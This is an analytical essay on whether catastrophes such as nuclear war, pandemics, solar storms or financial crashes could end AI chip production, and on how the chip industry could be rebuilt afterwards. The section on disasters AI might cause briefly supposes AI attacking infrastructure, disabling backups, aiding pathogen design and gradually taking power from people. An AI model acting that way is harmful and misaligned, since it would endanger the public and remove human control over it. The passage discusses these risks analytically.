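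A war between the United States and Russia or China would be far worse, even without a nuclear winter. The chip industry's main suppliers are in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The others are all American allies or have close military ties to Washington. Food would be easiest to find afterwards in Australia, New Zealand and parts of South America, which export a lot of it and are far from most targets. These places could probably keep farms, mines and some factories running, but none has a leading-edge fab. Singapore and Malaysia, near the equator, have older fabs and large packaging plants, but they depend on imported machines and materials, and Singapore imports more than 90% of its food.

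Some AI would survive such a war. If 2% of the chips running at the end of 2025 remained in working data centres in these countries, they would amount to 320,000 H100-equivalents, which could in principle hold 20,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model. If 10% failed each year, about 14,000 H100-equivalents would be left after thirty years. A government that wanted help with medicine or engineering could keep some of the chips running. Most people elsewhere would have no electricity, no connection and more urgent needs, so they would lose AI at once.

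The surviving countries would also be short of fuel, fertiliser and spare parts, and for many years they would probably not assign their best engineers to making chips. A large nuclear war is therefore the clearest candidate among the sudden shocks for causing peak compute.

### Pandemics and absent workers

Covid-19 did little to stop AI. World chip sales rose by about 7% in 2020 and 26% in 2021, partly because people working from home bought computers. OpenAI released GPT-3 in the pandemic's first year. The chip shortages that followed mostly hurt carmakers, which had cancelled orders and were behind other customers when they tried to order again.

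A pandemic deadlier than Covid-19 could disrupt AI progress more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, include pandemics among the events that could delay AI able to do nearly all valuable work for what people are paid to do it. They write that a pandemic could cause a recession, reduce investment in fabs, close borders, leave the supply chain short of staff, kill key researchers, and make the rest less productive. By their figures, the 1918 influenza killed about 1% of humanity, roughly ten times the share killed by Covid-19.

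Even so, losing 1% of its engineers would be a smaller loss than many companies have from resignations in an ordinary year. Fabs depend on specialists, but usually on more than one for each task. If n people share a skill and each has a probability p of dying, the chance that all of them die is pⁿ, assuming that the deaths are independent. The same formula gives the chance that all of them are absent on a given day:

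| People who share a skill | All die, if 1% of people die | All die, if 30% die | All absent, if 40% stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 9% | 16% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.24% | 1% |

If chipmaking needed 1,000 such skills, each shared by five people, a disease that killed 1% of those people would almost certainly leave every skill intact. If 40% of staff stayed at home, about ten skills would be missing on any given day, which could stop production until people returned. A disease that killed 30% would permanently wipe out two or three skills, and probably more in practice, since colleagues infect each other.

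In a pandemic like the 1918 influenza, staff absence is therefore the greater danger. Staff may be ill, caring for relatives, unable to cross a closed border or unwilling to risk infection. Chip companies have some protection because fabs are highly automated, and during Shanghai's 2022 lockdown chipmakers there kept production going by having workers live on site. Data centres need few enough technicians to do the same. It would be much harder to house everyone who runs the ports, chemical plants and power stations that fabs and data centres depend on.

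If too many power workers stayed away, data centres would lose electricity even though their chips still worked. This retreat would probably be short, because workers would return as the outbreak passed, a vaccine arrived or employers offered enough protection and pay. A collapse would require a disease that killed a large part of the skilled workforce in several countries, or one that kept people apart for so many years that they couldn't train successors.

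### Solar storms and long blackouts

The most intense geomagnetic storm on record struck in September 1859, after the Sun threw out a huge cloud of charged particles. *Space Weather Effects on Critical Infrastructure* (2023) gives the cloud's travel time to the Earth as 17.6 hours. Some telegraph stations caught fire, and some operators could still send messages after disconnecting their power supplies, because the storm was driving current through the wires. According to the paper, a repeat would be catastrophic, with effects comparable to those of a worldwide nuclear bombardment at high altitude.

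That comparison exaggerates the danger to chips. A solar storm induces slow currents in conductors many kilometres long, such as transmission lines, but it lacks the sudden pulse that lets a nuclear explosion damage small electronics directly. On the ground, it would mainly damage the large transformers that raise and lower the grid's voltage. Storms also threaten satellites and long-distance communication cables, so some users might be unable to reach data centres that still had power.

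In March 1989, a moderate solar storm caused seven failures on Quebec's grid within 57 seconds and brought the whole grid down. Most customers had electricity again after about nine hours. For a longer blackout, a storm would have to destroy many transformers rather than just trip safety switches. Large transformers are built to order and can weigh hundreds of tons, and utilities keep few spares. In 2024 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for a new one at about one and a half to four years. Utilities could shorten this by moving transformers from less important sites and giving damaged regions priority for new ones, but the factories that make them would also need electricity.

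Estimates of the economic damage differ widely. *Preparing for the Next Carrington* (2026) cites one study in which a once-in-a-century solar storm costs Britain £15.9 billion, or £0.9 billion with better forecasting and a more resilient grid. These figures suggest that preparation could prevent 94% of the loss. It also cites an estimate that transformer damage and grid failure would cost the United States more than $1 trillion, roughly 3% of a year's output today. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* reports that the US cybersecurity agency is less hopeful about large-scale protection and considers the known measures too expensive for utilities to adopt. Oughton (2021), in *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather*, cautions that understanding of these hazards is still "relatively embryonic" compared with that of earthquakes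 or hurricanes. The results also depend heavily on modellers' assumptions about how infrastructure fails.

On-site power would keep data centres running for a while. Batteries cover the first minutes until diesel generators start, and the tanks typically hold enough fuel for a day or two. Refuelling a large site after that would be impractical, because a site drawing one gigawatt would burn about six million litres of diesel a day, or around 180 tanker loads. The gas-fired power stations that some developers are building would last longer, as long as gas kept arriving. But gas fields and pipelines often use electric equipment, and in Texas in February 2021 power cuts reduced the gas supply, which caused more power cuts.

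The same freeze shut Samsung's fab in Austin, which needed more than a month to recover from an outage of a few days. A short blackout therefore does more harm to a fab than to a data centre, and backup generators cannot replace a fab's normal supply. Solar storms do most damage to grids nearer the magnetic poles, so the leading fabs, in Taiwan, are less exposed than most American data centres, which are much closer to the poles. Distance is only partial protection, though, since the storm of 1859 produced auroras close to the equator.

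A severe storm is therefore more likely to cut power to data centres than to end chipmaking. If a quarter of American AI compute had no power for a year, the world would lose 18% of its AI compute, or about two and a half months of recent growth. Even if every American data centre lost power, the rest of the world would have as much AI compute as the whole world had about sixteen months earlier. Operators could restart the American chips as power returned.

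Grid operators could reconnect AI data centres before the wider recovery was complete if governments gave them priority. Supplying AI's 22 gigawatts would take only about 44 large transformers at each stage between the power station and the data centre, if each carried half a gigawatt. A blackout could turn into a collapse only if it lasted years in most chipmaking countries at once, causing suppliers to close and engineers to leave.

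### Invention in the Great Depression

Depressions leave power stations and engineers in place, which helped technology keep advancing in the 1930s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that US applications for utility patents, which cover inventions, fell by over 40% in the Great Depression and didn't regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. However, they add that people still invented a lot in the 1930s and that technology broadly continued to advance.

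The figures need some correction. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008) gives these numbers of applications:

| Year | Applications | Compared with 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 89,752 | |
| 1933 | 56,558 | −37% |
| 1938 | 66,874 | −25% |
| 1941 | 52,339 | −42% |
| 1943 | 45,493 | −49% |
| 1946 | 81,056 | −10% |
| 1951 | 60,438 | −33% |
| 1965 | 94,629 | +5% |

Patent applications fell by 37% during the Depression and had partly recovered by 1938. They didn't fall more than 40% below the peak until 1941, during the Second World War. After a short post-war boom they fell again, even though the American economy was growing. So the date of 1965 is right, but the Depression can't fully explain it. A patent count is also a poor measure of progress, because a new type of bottle cap counts as much as nylon. And even in the worst year, 1943, inventors filed more applications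 than in 1901.

Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?* reports that, nationally, firms' patents fell much less during the Great Depression than those of independent inventors, who had produced about 70% of all patents in the 1920s. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) compared counties where many banks suspended business with counties where few did. Independent inventors' patents fell 13% further in the harder-hit counties, and the gap persisted for seventy years. The lost patents tended to be of lower quality. Large firms increased their patenting in those counties, probably in part by hiring people who could no longer work alone.

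These results are fairly reassuring for AI, because a few very large companies own most of the chips. A depression might bankrupt many start-ups and send their researchers to Google or Microsoft. However, Babina and colleagues found similar effects only with measures of financial disruption, not with unemployment or falling retail sales. The frontier laboratories rely on outside investors for most of their spending, so in this respect they resemble the independent inventors more than the large firms.

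Public budgets can be even more fragile. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that the mild recession of 1969 may have delayed interplanetary travel by decades, because it affected what Congress would spend on successors to the Apollo programme. Unlike space exploration, which had one main customer, AI has many, including companies that would want it more if it helped them cut costs.

### Whether computing grew steadily through the 1930s

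The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson concludes in *moores law over 125 years* (2023) that the pace of innovation is independent of the economy, and that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the long-term trend in computing. He extends a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that shows how much computation a constant dollar has bought since about 1900, and the points lie along a smooth upward curve.

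The early part of that curve is much less certain than it looks. Experts on the history of computing disagree enormously about the years before the electronic computer:

| Source | Pace in the early 20th century | Implied gain over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| *moores law over 125 years* | Doubling every two years | 1,000,000 times |
| Kurzweil's *SingularityisNear Appendix* | Doubling every three years | 10,000 times |
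| Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT* | A thousandfold gain over manual methods from 1900 to 1940 | 1,000 times |
| Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* | About 3% a year | 3 times |

Some of these figures describe speed and others price, but that can't explain a gap of this size. Nordhaus's evidence is the most transparent. He compared the performance of 253 devices on a scale where a person calculating by hand scores 1. The median machine scores about 18 for 1900–1939 and about 1,700 for the 1940s. He estimates that the cost of a calculation fell less than twentyfold between manual arithmetic and the 1940s. Progress before then was roughly as fast as in the rest of the economy.

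Nordhaus found a sharp break in the trend, most likely in 1944. If he is right, the Second World War sped up the development of computing. Governments paid for electronic machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells, and the United States built its machines far from the fighting. A war that destroyed the leading fabs would have very different consequences.

Nordhaus's data are too sparse to show whether the Depression slowed computing. They cover 32 technologies from before 1940, but only 12 have reasonably reliable price and performance figures, and he warns of large errors before 1945. His averages also group 1900 to 1939 together, so a slump of several years could easily go unnoticed.

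Peak compute concerns how many machines exist, which even an accurate chart of the best machines can't show, because one excellent prototype is enough to continue the curve. Nordhaus's production figures are more relevant but end too early. Companies made about 120,000 calculating devices from 1901 to 1910 and 780,000 in the next decade, so the First World War didn't prevent rapid growth in the stock. For the 1930s, we can say only that invention continued and that computing soon advanced much faster than before.

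### A crash in AI investment

An AI crash could happen without a general depression, or start one. *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs* (Lichtenberg and Kumar, 2026) describes how a crash might spread. AI companies pay for a large share of their chips with debt, some of it through private lenders and separate companies set up to hold the loans. They also invest in one another and promise to buy one another's services. Many of the loans use existing chips as collateral, so a lender can seize and sell the chips if the borrower stops paying.

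Suppose companies borrow $70 against every $100 of chips. If one defaults, its lender sells the chips, and the extra supply pushes the price down by 40%. The other companies now owe $70 on chips worth $60. Their lenders may demand repayment or refuse to renew the loans, which forces more sales and lowers the price again. The banks that fund the private lenders could lose money too, and Lichtenberg and Kumar warn that this might cause a wider recession.

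They also suggest that customers finding AI too expensive could be a trigger. Microsoft cancelled most of its direct licences for Anthropic's coding tool after employees used AI more than expected, and Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for such tools in four months. These examples are ambiguous, because a company that uses up its budget early evidently wants the product. Their article, a commentary, describes a plausible mechanism but gives no total for the debt secured on chips, so it doesn't show how large the damage would be.

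Investors and lenders would lose a lot of money in such a crash, but the chips would still work. When the price of an H100 falls, its next owner can make a profit at a much lower rent. Even if the rent fell by 80%, it would still be about three times the cost of the chip's electricity. Bankrupt owners would therefore sell most chips to buyers who would run them, perhaps universities, banks or rivals with no debt.

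Users might even gain at first, because cheaper chips would make AI cheaper to use, and small laboratories could afford experiments that only the largest companies can pay for now. If a bankrupt developer's best model disappeared, people would have to use the next best one, but the developer's creditors would have good reason to sell the weights instead of deleting them. The closest parallel is the telecoms crash of 2001, which ruined many companies that had laid fibre-optic cable but left their cable in the ground for others to use cheaply.

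A depression would slow AI progress more than it would reduce access to existing models. Nobody would pay for a much larger training run with hardware prices falling and investors gone, so frontier models might improve slowly for several years. Deliveries of new chips would also drop because surplus chips would compete with them. World chip sales fell by about a third in 2001 and didn't return to their 2000 level until 2004.

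If annual deliveries of AI chips now equal 60% of the stock and 10% of the stock fails each year, a fall of that size in deliveries would still leave the stock growing by 30% a year. If deliveries instead fell by 90% and stayed there for three years, working compute would shrink by only about 11%, which many people would not notice after a glut. By then the surplus would be smaller and buyers would start ordering again. A crash would cause a collapse only if it bankrupted essential suppliers and no government or competitor rescued them, even though the phones and cars that also need their products were still selling.

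### Disasters that AI itself might cause

AI could also interrupt its own progress. It might help someone make a pathogen or attack infrastructure, or it might put so many people out of work that its customers could no longer pay. AI depends on the society it would be damaging, so any of these could slow it long before the industry reached its technical limits.

Engineered pathogens could do the most damage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect progress in AI to make natural pandemics less dangerous by speeding up vaccines and treatments, but to make engineered ones more likely. They say computers can already help design toxic and infectious agents. So far, no known outbreak has come from a pathogen designed with AI. Turning a design into an epidemic takes laboratory skill, materials and a way to spread the pathogen. If someone succeeded, the effect on chipmaking would depend on the death rate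 and on how long people stayed away from work.

Cyberattacks are better documented, though people, not AI, carried out the best-known ones. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that power, communications, transport, finance and health care depend on one another, so a failure in one can disrupt the rest, but it becomes systemic only if backup equipment, other suppliers, emergency services and manual procedures all fail to contain it. AI might make containment harder by attacking many targets at once or disabling the backups first. But if it blacked out a region, it would also shut down the data centres there, possibly including the ones it was running on.

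Sienicki and Sienicki point out that AI could also take power from people gradually, without any such incident. The fabs might then keep running, and compute wouldn't peak.

War could also delay AI by years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a country close to building AI that could replace most workers would threaten its rivals' exports, economies and military position. A rival might then attack while it still could, with conventional, nuclear or cyber weapons. This argument is about motives and no war has yet tested it, but it implies that the risk of losing the chip supply may rise as AI improves.

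Governments would probably intervene before most of these disasters grew large enough to end AI. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after an incident that did hardly any physical damage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect much more regulation if computers start to replace people at rapidly falling cost, because workers would fear for their jobs and governments would worry about security. Such intervention would make AI progress plateau.

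Mass unemployment could limit AI even if governments did nothing. A company that replaces workers saves their wages, but those workers then have less to spend at other companies. If incomes fell faster than prices, sales and advertising would shrink, and so would the money available for chips. AI has not yet caused a depression, and some current evidence points against one. Lichtenberg and Kumar quote an Nvidia executive saying that computing costs far more than the employees do. AI that expensive can't replace most workers profitably. If it became cheap enough to do so, its owners would make much larger profits, which they could spend or governments could tax and pay out to the unemployed. A slump could still come first if people lost their jobs within a few years and politicians took longer to agree on how to support them.

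## Whether a lost chip industry could be rebuilt

A breakdown in chipmaking would halt AI for decades only if nobody could restore production sooner. Losing only Taiwan's fabs would probably cause three to five years of severe chip shortages. But after a large nuclear war or several generations of population decline, engineers might have to rebuild the industry using textbooks, broken equipment and the help of a few old colleagues who remembered the work.

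### What blueprints leave out

Tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that nobody has fully written down, disappears with the last person who has it. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applies this idea to the atomic bomb. It argues that if all design work stopped and no new designers learned from the old ones, humanity would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. Later engineers could still make one, but they would have to reinvent much of it. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) suggests that a gap of two generations might be long enough for this to happen.

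The evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty weapons scientists and from the history of each country's programme. Physicists understood the principle of the bomb by early 1943, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was engineering, such as casting explosives evenly and finding crucibles that could hold molten metal.

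Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, but they took longer:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No |

The Soviet atomic bomb team had a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet its leader said it had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. He asked for 70 people and needed many times that number. Britain could call on scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that plutonium wouldn't corrode. The British team also filled gaps in the explosives with adhesive tape.

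These times are a rough guide at best. MacKenzie points out that they include producing the plutonium or uranium, which needed a new industry, and that the countries differed in money and urgency. The first bomb also helped its imitators by showing which materials and designs worked. All five countries succeeded within a decade, so missing tacit knowledge slowed copying but didn't prevent it.

When Intel opens a new fab, it follows a policy called Copy Exactly and reproduces an existing fab down to details such as the lengths of pipes, because its engineers can't be sure which details matter. A company that has lost the original fab has nothing to copy. On the other hand, chip engineers can learn from every wafer they make, whereas bomb designers could carry out only a few full tests. But chip engineers have to meet a much higher standard, because a bomb has to work only once and a fab has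 to print billions of tiny features correctly on thousands of wafers a week.

### Fogbank

The United States has had to relearn a lost manufacturing process. In 2000 it began to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched nuclear warhead that contains a secret material called Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the government had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and had kept few records. Almost everyone who had made it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

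A new factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 its final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort failed to solve the problem in time, so the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule. These problems cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute material.

In 2009, Los Alamos reported that the original raw material had contained an impurity essential to Fogbank, which modern purification removed. The workers of the 1980s hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so better records of what they knew would not have been enough to reproduce Fogbank.

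Mismanagement weakens Fogbank as evidence of lost skill. GAO blames much of the delay on management, which set an unrealistic construction schedule, took money from the pilot plant and put off work on a substitute. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning and incompetence mattered at least as much as the loss of trained staff. It also reports that the government had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Relearning the process after roughly twenty years therefore delayed the warhead by about one year.

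Making a chip takes hundreds of processes rather than one. Suppose engineers had to recover 300, and one in ten had a hidden problem like Fogbank's. Separate teams could work on the 30 problems at the same time, but they couldn't tell from a faulty chip which process had spoiled it, and one fault can hide another. The Fogbank team also had laboratories, suppliers and a rich government to support it. After a collapse, engineers might have to rebuild those as well.

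### Lost skills in Tasmania

The best-known case of a society losing technology is Tasmania. Rising seas separated it from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes how bone tools became rarer and then disappeared about 3,500 years ago. One site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago. The Tasmanians also lost, or never developed, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

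Henrich explains the losses by the small number of people who could learn from each other. In his model, each of N people tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but luck and experiment spread the results around that level, by an amount β, so a few people do better than their teacher. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

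Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

A larger group is more likely to include somebody who surpasses the teacher, and everybody can copy that person next. Skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), so harder skills need more people:

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | People needed to maintain it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 615 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Isolation could therefore have destroyed the hardest crafts while leaving simple ones intact. The record partly fits this, because the Tasmanians made small improvements to their stone tools while their bone tools declined.

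The archaeology and the model both have critics. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and most archaeologists think people stopped fishing then, but some of the older bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that his argument doesn't depend on fishing. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how skills vary and how carefully people choose whom to copy. The second assumption is crucial because if children just copied their parents, average skill would change by −α + 0.577β each generation, whatever the size of the group. Vaesen and several colleagues concluded in 2016 that population size deserves little confidence as an explanation for such changes.

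Tasmania is a poor guide to how quickly chipmaking might disappear or return. Its losses took thousands of years, in a society without writing. Chipmaking experts could be gone within one working lifetime, but their successors would have libraries, old chips and machines to take apart. Readers of Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010) disagreed about how much these would help. One thought that people with enough good information could recover any skill they needed. Another noted that most people in a similar discussion elsewhere doubted that technical records were enough without living experts. The bomb programmes suggest that records help engineers avoid many mistakes, but that engineers still need practice.

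### The ladder argument

Even if engineers still knew how to make advanced chips, a new industry might not have the money to develop them. Sales of calculator chips helped pay for the factories that made chips for personal computers. Computer sales then paid for phone chips, and phone sales paid for much of the technology in AI chips. Each generation cost more to develop than the last. Companies could afford this because they already had customers, but those customers would be gone after a collapse.

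ASML says it spent more than €6 billion developing EUV lithography, mostly while its income came from older machines. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to contribute nearly €1.4 billion to ASML's research, out of their earnings from older chips. TSMC's capital spending of $41 billion in 2025 was about a third of its revenue. A company with a hundredth of TSMC's sales that invested the same share of them would have about $400 million a year to spend, and would need decades to save for one leading fab.

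But in the early 1960s, when integrated circuits cost around $50 each, the American government bought almost all of them, for missiles and the Apollo programme. By 1965 the average price had fallen below $10 and private buyers were becoming important. A government that needed chips for radios, power stations or weapons could start this process again if it could collect enough taxes to pay for them.

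Salvage might make the intermediate stages of rebuilding harder. The processor in a discarded phone is thousands of times faster than anything a small new fab could make at first, and since chips wear out slowly, scrap dealers might undercut the fab for decades. The fab could still sell parts that salvage didn't supply, such as replacement controllers for pumps and power units, but that market is smaller than the one that funded the chip industry's original progress.

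Salvaged equipment would also help engineers skip some stages of development. Early chip designers drew circuits by hand, but engineers rebuilding the industry could use old laptops to design and simulate circuits and to control the machinery. Latecomers have skipped stages before. Samsung began making advanced memory chips in 1983 and was among the world's leaders within about ten years. However, it could license designs, hire engineers trained in America, and buy machines from companies that already made them.

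### How much faster a second attempt would go

A single advance in chipmaking can take decades to develop. The Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita demonstrated the idea of EUV lithography in the mid-1980s. American laboratories began substantial programmes in the early 1990s, and Intel formed a consortium to develop the technology in 1997. Samsung and TSMC reached volume production in 2018 and 2019, about 25 years after serious investment began.

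Companies spent some of that time choosing between approaches. Several put large sums into X-rays and electron beams, which a second attempt could ignore. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* notes that the industry has considered and rejected X-rays twice, and describes today's manufacturing as the product of over sixty years of tinkering. But engineers spent much of the 25 years making the chosen approach work, and knowing which approach to choose would shorten that work much less. They had to raise the power of the light source, polish mirrors almost to the smoothness of single atoms, and keep droplets of molten tin from dirtying the mirrors.

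China is now making a second attempt. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine after about six years of government effort. The machine generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target was 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the second attempt will take about 11 years, compared with 25 for the first.

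That is close to the best case for a rebuilding effort. The Chinese team includes former ASML engineers and uses parts from older machines, and it can buy almost everything else from a working world economy. Survivors of a collapse might have the machines but not the engineers. Iraq was in a similar position in the 1980s, when it bought specialised furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs for its nuclear weapons programme. In 1991, about fifteen years into the programme, it still had no bomb. MacKenzie attributes this largely to a lack of skilled staff, although an Israeli air raid had also disabled the reactor that might have supplied plutonium.

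It took about 63 years to get from the first integrated circuits to the H100. At the pace of China's EUV project, repeating that progress would take 28 years. Without experienced people or suppliers, it might be no faster than the first time. These estimates leave out the time needed to restore order, farming and electricity, so a collapse that destroyed the entire industry could easily last for decades.

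### Chips of the 1970s, 1990s and 2020s

Engineers could restore simple chips much sooner, but these would do very little for AI:

| Period | Example | Transistors | Number needed to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Intel 8080 (1974) | About 5,000 | More than a billion |
| 1990s | Intel Pentium (1993) | 3.1 million | More than 10 million |
| 2010s | Nvidia V100 (2017) | 21 billion | About 16 |
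| 2020s | Nvidia H100 (2022) | 80 billion | 1 |

A small group could make chips like those of the 1970s. In 2021 a student, Sam Zeloof, made a chip with 100 transistors in his parents' garage, although he used second-hand equipment and bought his materials. Such chips could control machinery and restore basic communications. A factory for 1990s chips would need purer chemicals and precise optical machines. It could bring back personal computers and the internet, but nobody could train a large language model with either kind of chip.

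However, AI doesn't need the most advanced chipmaking technology. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s and reportedly trained GPT-4 on A100s, and TSMC made both chips without EUV light. An industry that had recovered the technology of about 2017 could therefore train useful models again, well before the world regained its old peak of compute. Matching the compute running at the end of 2025 would take roughly 250 million V100s, which would draw about 77 gigawatts, seven times as much as H100s providing the same compute.

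Splitting Infinity claims that chip technology about ten years old is roughly accessible to any country, because the secrets have spread and companies can buy the equipment and hire people who have used it. The author is openly unsure of the essay's conclusions, and few countries have tested this claim. If it is broadly right, losing only the leading fabs would set AI hardware back about ten years. We can infer little from it about a collapse that also eliminated the equipment sellers.

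### How many people advanced chips require

The science fiction writer Charles Stross's 2010 essay "Insufficient Data" suggests that it takes at least 100 million people to maintain today's level of technology. Civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, according to the extract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, and others would have to mine rare metals and train replacements. Stross imagines a speciality with only 500 practitioners. If each worked for 25 years, the speciality would need 20 newly trained people a year to keep the number steady.

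His upper limit is about a billion people, roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial parts of China. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes this figure and his reasons for it. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* gives a figure of 600 million, which is the population of the United States plus guesses for the foreigners who supply it and the people who supply them. It suggests that this population could produce most of the world's information technology and continue to innovate.

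All of these figures are estimates, and they concern a whole civilisation that is already running. For chips alone, the present supply chain gives a starting point. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States together have about 640 million people, while about two million people worldwide work directly in the chip industry. If half of a population works and 1% of the workers can make chips, two million chip workers require a population of 400 million. If 5% can, 80 million people are enough. A smaller industry would need fewer workers, but not proportionally fewer, because a fab that makes half as many wafers still needs nearly all of the same specialities.

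The size of the market may be a tighter limit than the number of experts. World chip sales were almost $800 billion in 2025. If a population of 100 million spent as much per person on chips as the world does today, it would spend about $10 billion a year, which is less than a leading-edge fab often costs. It could comfortably afford a 1990s factory, which cost around $1 billion. To support today's technology, it would have to spend a much larger share of its income on chips or accept very slow progress.

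Rebuilding the chip industry would depend on trade as well as population size. Several isolated groups of 100 million people would each have to pay the full fixed cost of a fab. If they could trade, one might make lithography machines while another purified chemicals, as countries do now. Reopening shipping routes could therefore restore the industry faster than population growth would.

### Coal, wood and rivers

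A deep collapse might also leave survivors without fuel they could easily extract. The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilisation, and later asked in the magazine *Aeon* whether people could industrialise without fossil fuels. The first industrial revolution used coal that miners could dig with simple tools, but most of the most accessible coal and oil is now gone. Extracting much of the rest takes heavy machinery, which depends on industry.

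Dartnell considers charcoal the best substitute for coal in furnaces. Brazil already makes some of its iron with charcoal from eucalyptus plantations. But forests grow slowly and compete with farms for land. Water and wind could supply mechanical power and electricity. He concludes that industrialising without coal would be very difficult but perhaps possible in places such as Canada and Scandinavia, which have fast rivers and large forests.

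In reply, the philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that enough easily accessible coal remains for another industrial revolution, although less will be left if we keep burning it. Surface mines still produce more than 60% of America's coal, and some seams in Wyoming are tens of metres thick. Survivors would also inherit dams, solar panels and large amounts of refined steel and copper, so they would need less heat to obtain these metals than the first industrial societies did.

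A shortage of fuel therefore seems more likely to slow a general recovery than to prevent chipmaking. Chip factories use a lot of electricity, but a whole chip industry needs little compared with a continent's supply. In 2024 TSMC used electricity equal to about 0.5% of the world's hydroelectric output. Norway already smelts silicon with hydropower. The chemicals that now come from oil and gas would be harder to replace, but chipmaking needs small enough quantities that costly substitutes would be practical.

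### What surviving AI could contribute

Engineers rebuilding the industry might be able to use an open-weight model, which no earlier engineers had. A few surviving chips are enough to run one, and it contains much of the published literature on chemistry, optics and electronics. For people without teachers, it could be much more useful than a library, because they could use it to explain a textbook, translate a Japanese manual or suggest why a furnace keeps cracking its crucibles.

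The weakness of an AI model is that it learned mostly from published text, which leaves out chipmakers' secret process settings and their engineers' tacit knowledge. It can also give a confident but wrong answer, which would waste a lot of time if a test took months. Nuclear weapons laboratories had a similar experience with simulation. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of Mackenzie and Spinardi's argument, describes programs of up to a million lines that ran on the fastest supercomputers. The weapons designers insisted that they still needed human judgement. But they were speaking in the 1990s about programs that could calculate an explosion but, unlike current AI, could not propose the next experiment.

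An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States has estimated how much chipmaking would speed up with an AI that could do all office work at ten times human speed. Such a system could trace defects to their causes, search for better machine settings, plan construction and train technicians. It could not make concrete set sooner, or shorten the weeks or months that new equipment has to run before its hidden weaknesses appear. A wafer can take months to pass through a fab, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350 that no simulation would predict. Some faults show up only when the fab processes a thousand wafers a day.

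The engineer guesses that AI would raise annual growth in advanced chip production from 14% to about 17 or 18% over the next two or three years, but is fairly confident about the bottlenecks. Humanoid robots would change little, because leading fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair.

The estimate is for a healthy industry with plenty of experts, so AI might help more where experts were scarce. Suppose a new team needs 40 rounds of experiments, each with three months of processing and one month of analysis. The work takes more than 13 years. If AI makes the analysis instant, it still takes ten years. If AI also chooses experiments so well that 20 rounds are enough, it takes five. More of the benefit would come from needing fewer experiments than from faster analysis.

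AI could do more if it were available before the last experts died. It could interview them, watch them repair machines and compare their explanations with the fab's records. But this has limits. Fogbank's makers, for example, couldn't have mentioned an impurity they didn't know was important.

### An industry that only AI could run

AI could also make recovery harder if chip companies came to depend on it. They would hire fewer junior engineers once AI could do that work, so experts would have fewer people to train. If the 500 practitioners in Stross's speciality were spread evenly over 25-year careers and training stopped today, 300 would be left after ten years, 100 after twenty and none after twenty-five. Fabs might run better than ever throughout that time, so the loss would be easy to miss.

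People can also lose skills while they are still at work. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22% when they worked without it afterwards. The study was observational and lasted only months, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The result is still worrying for industries that expect people to take over in an emergency.

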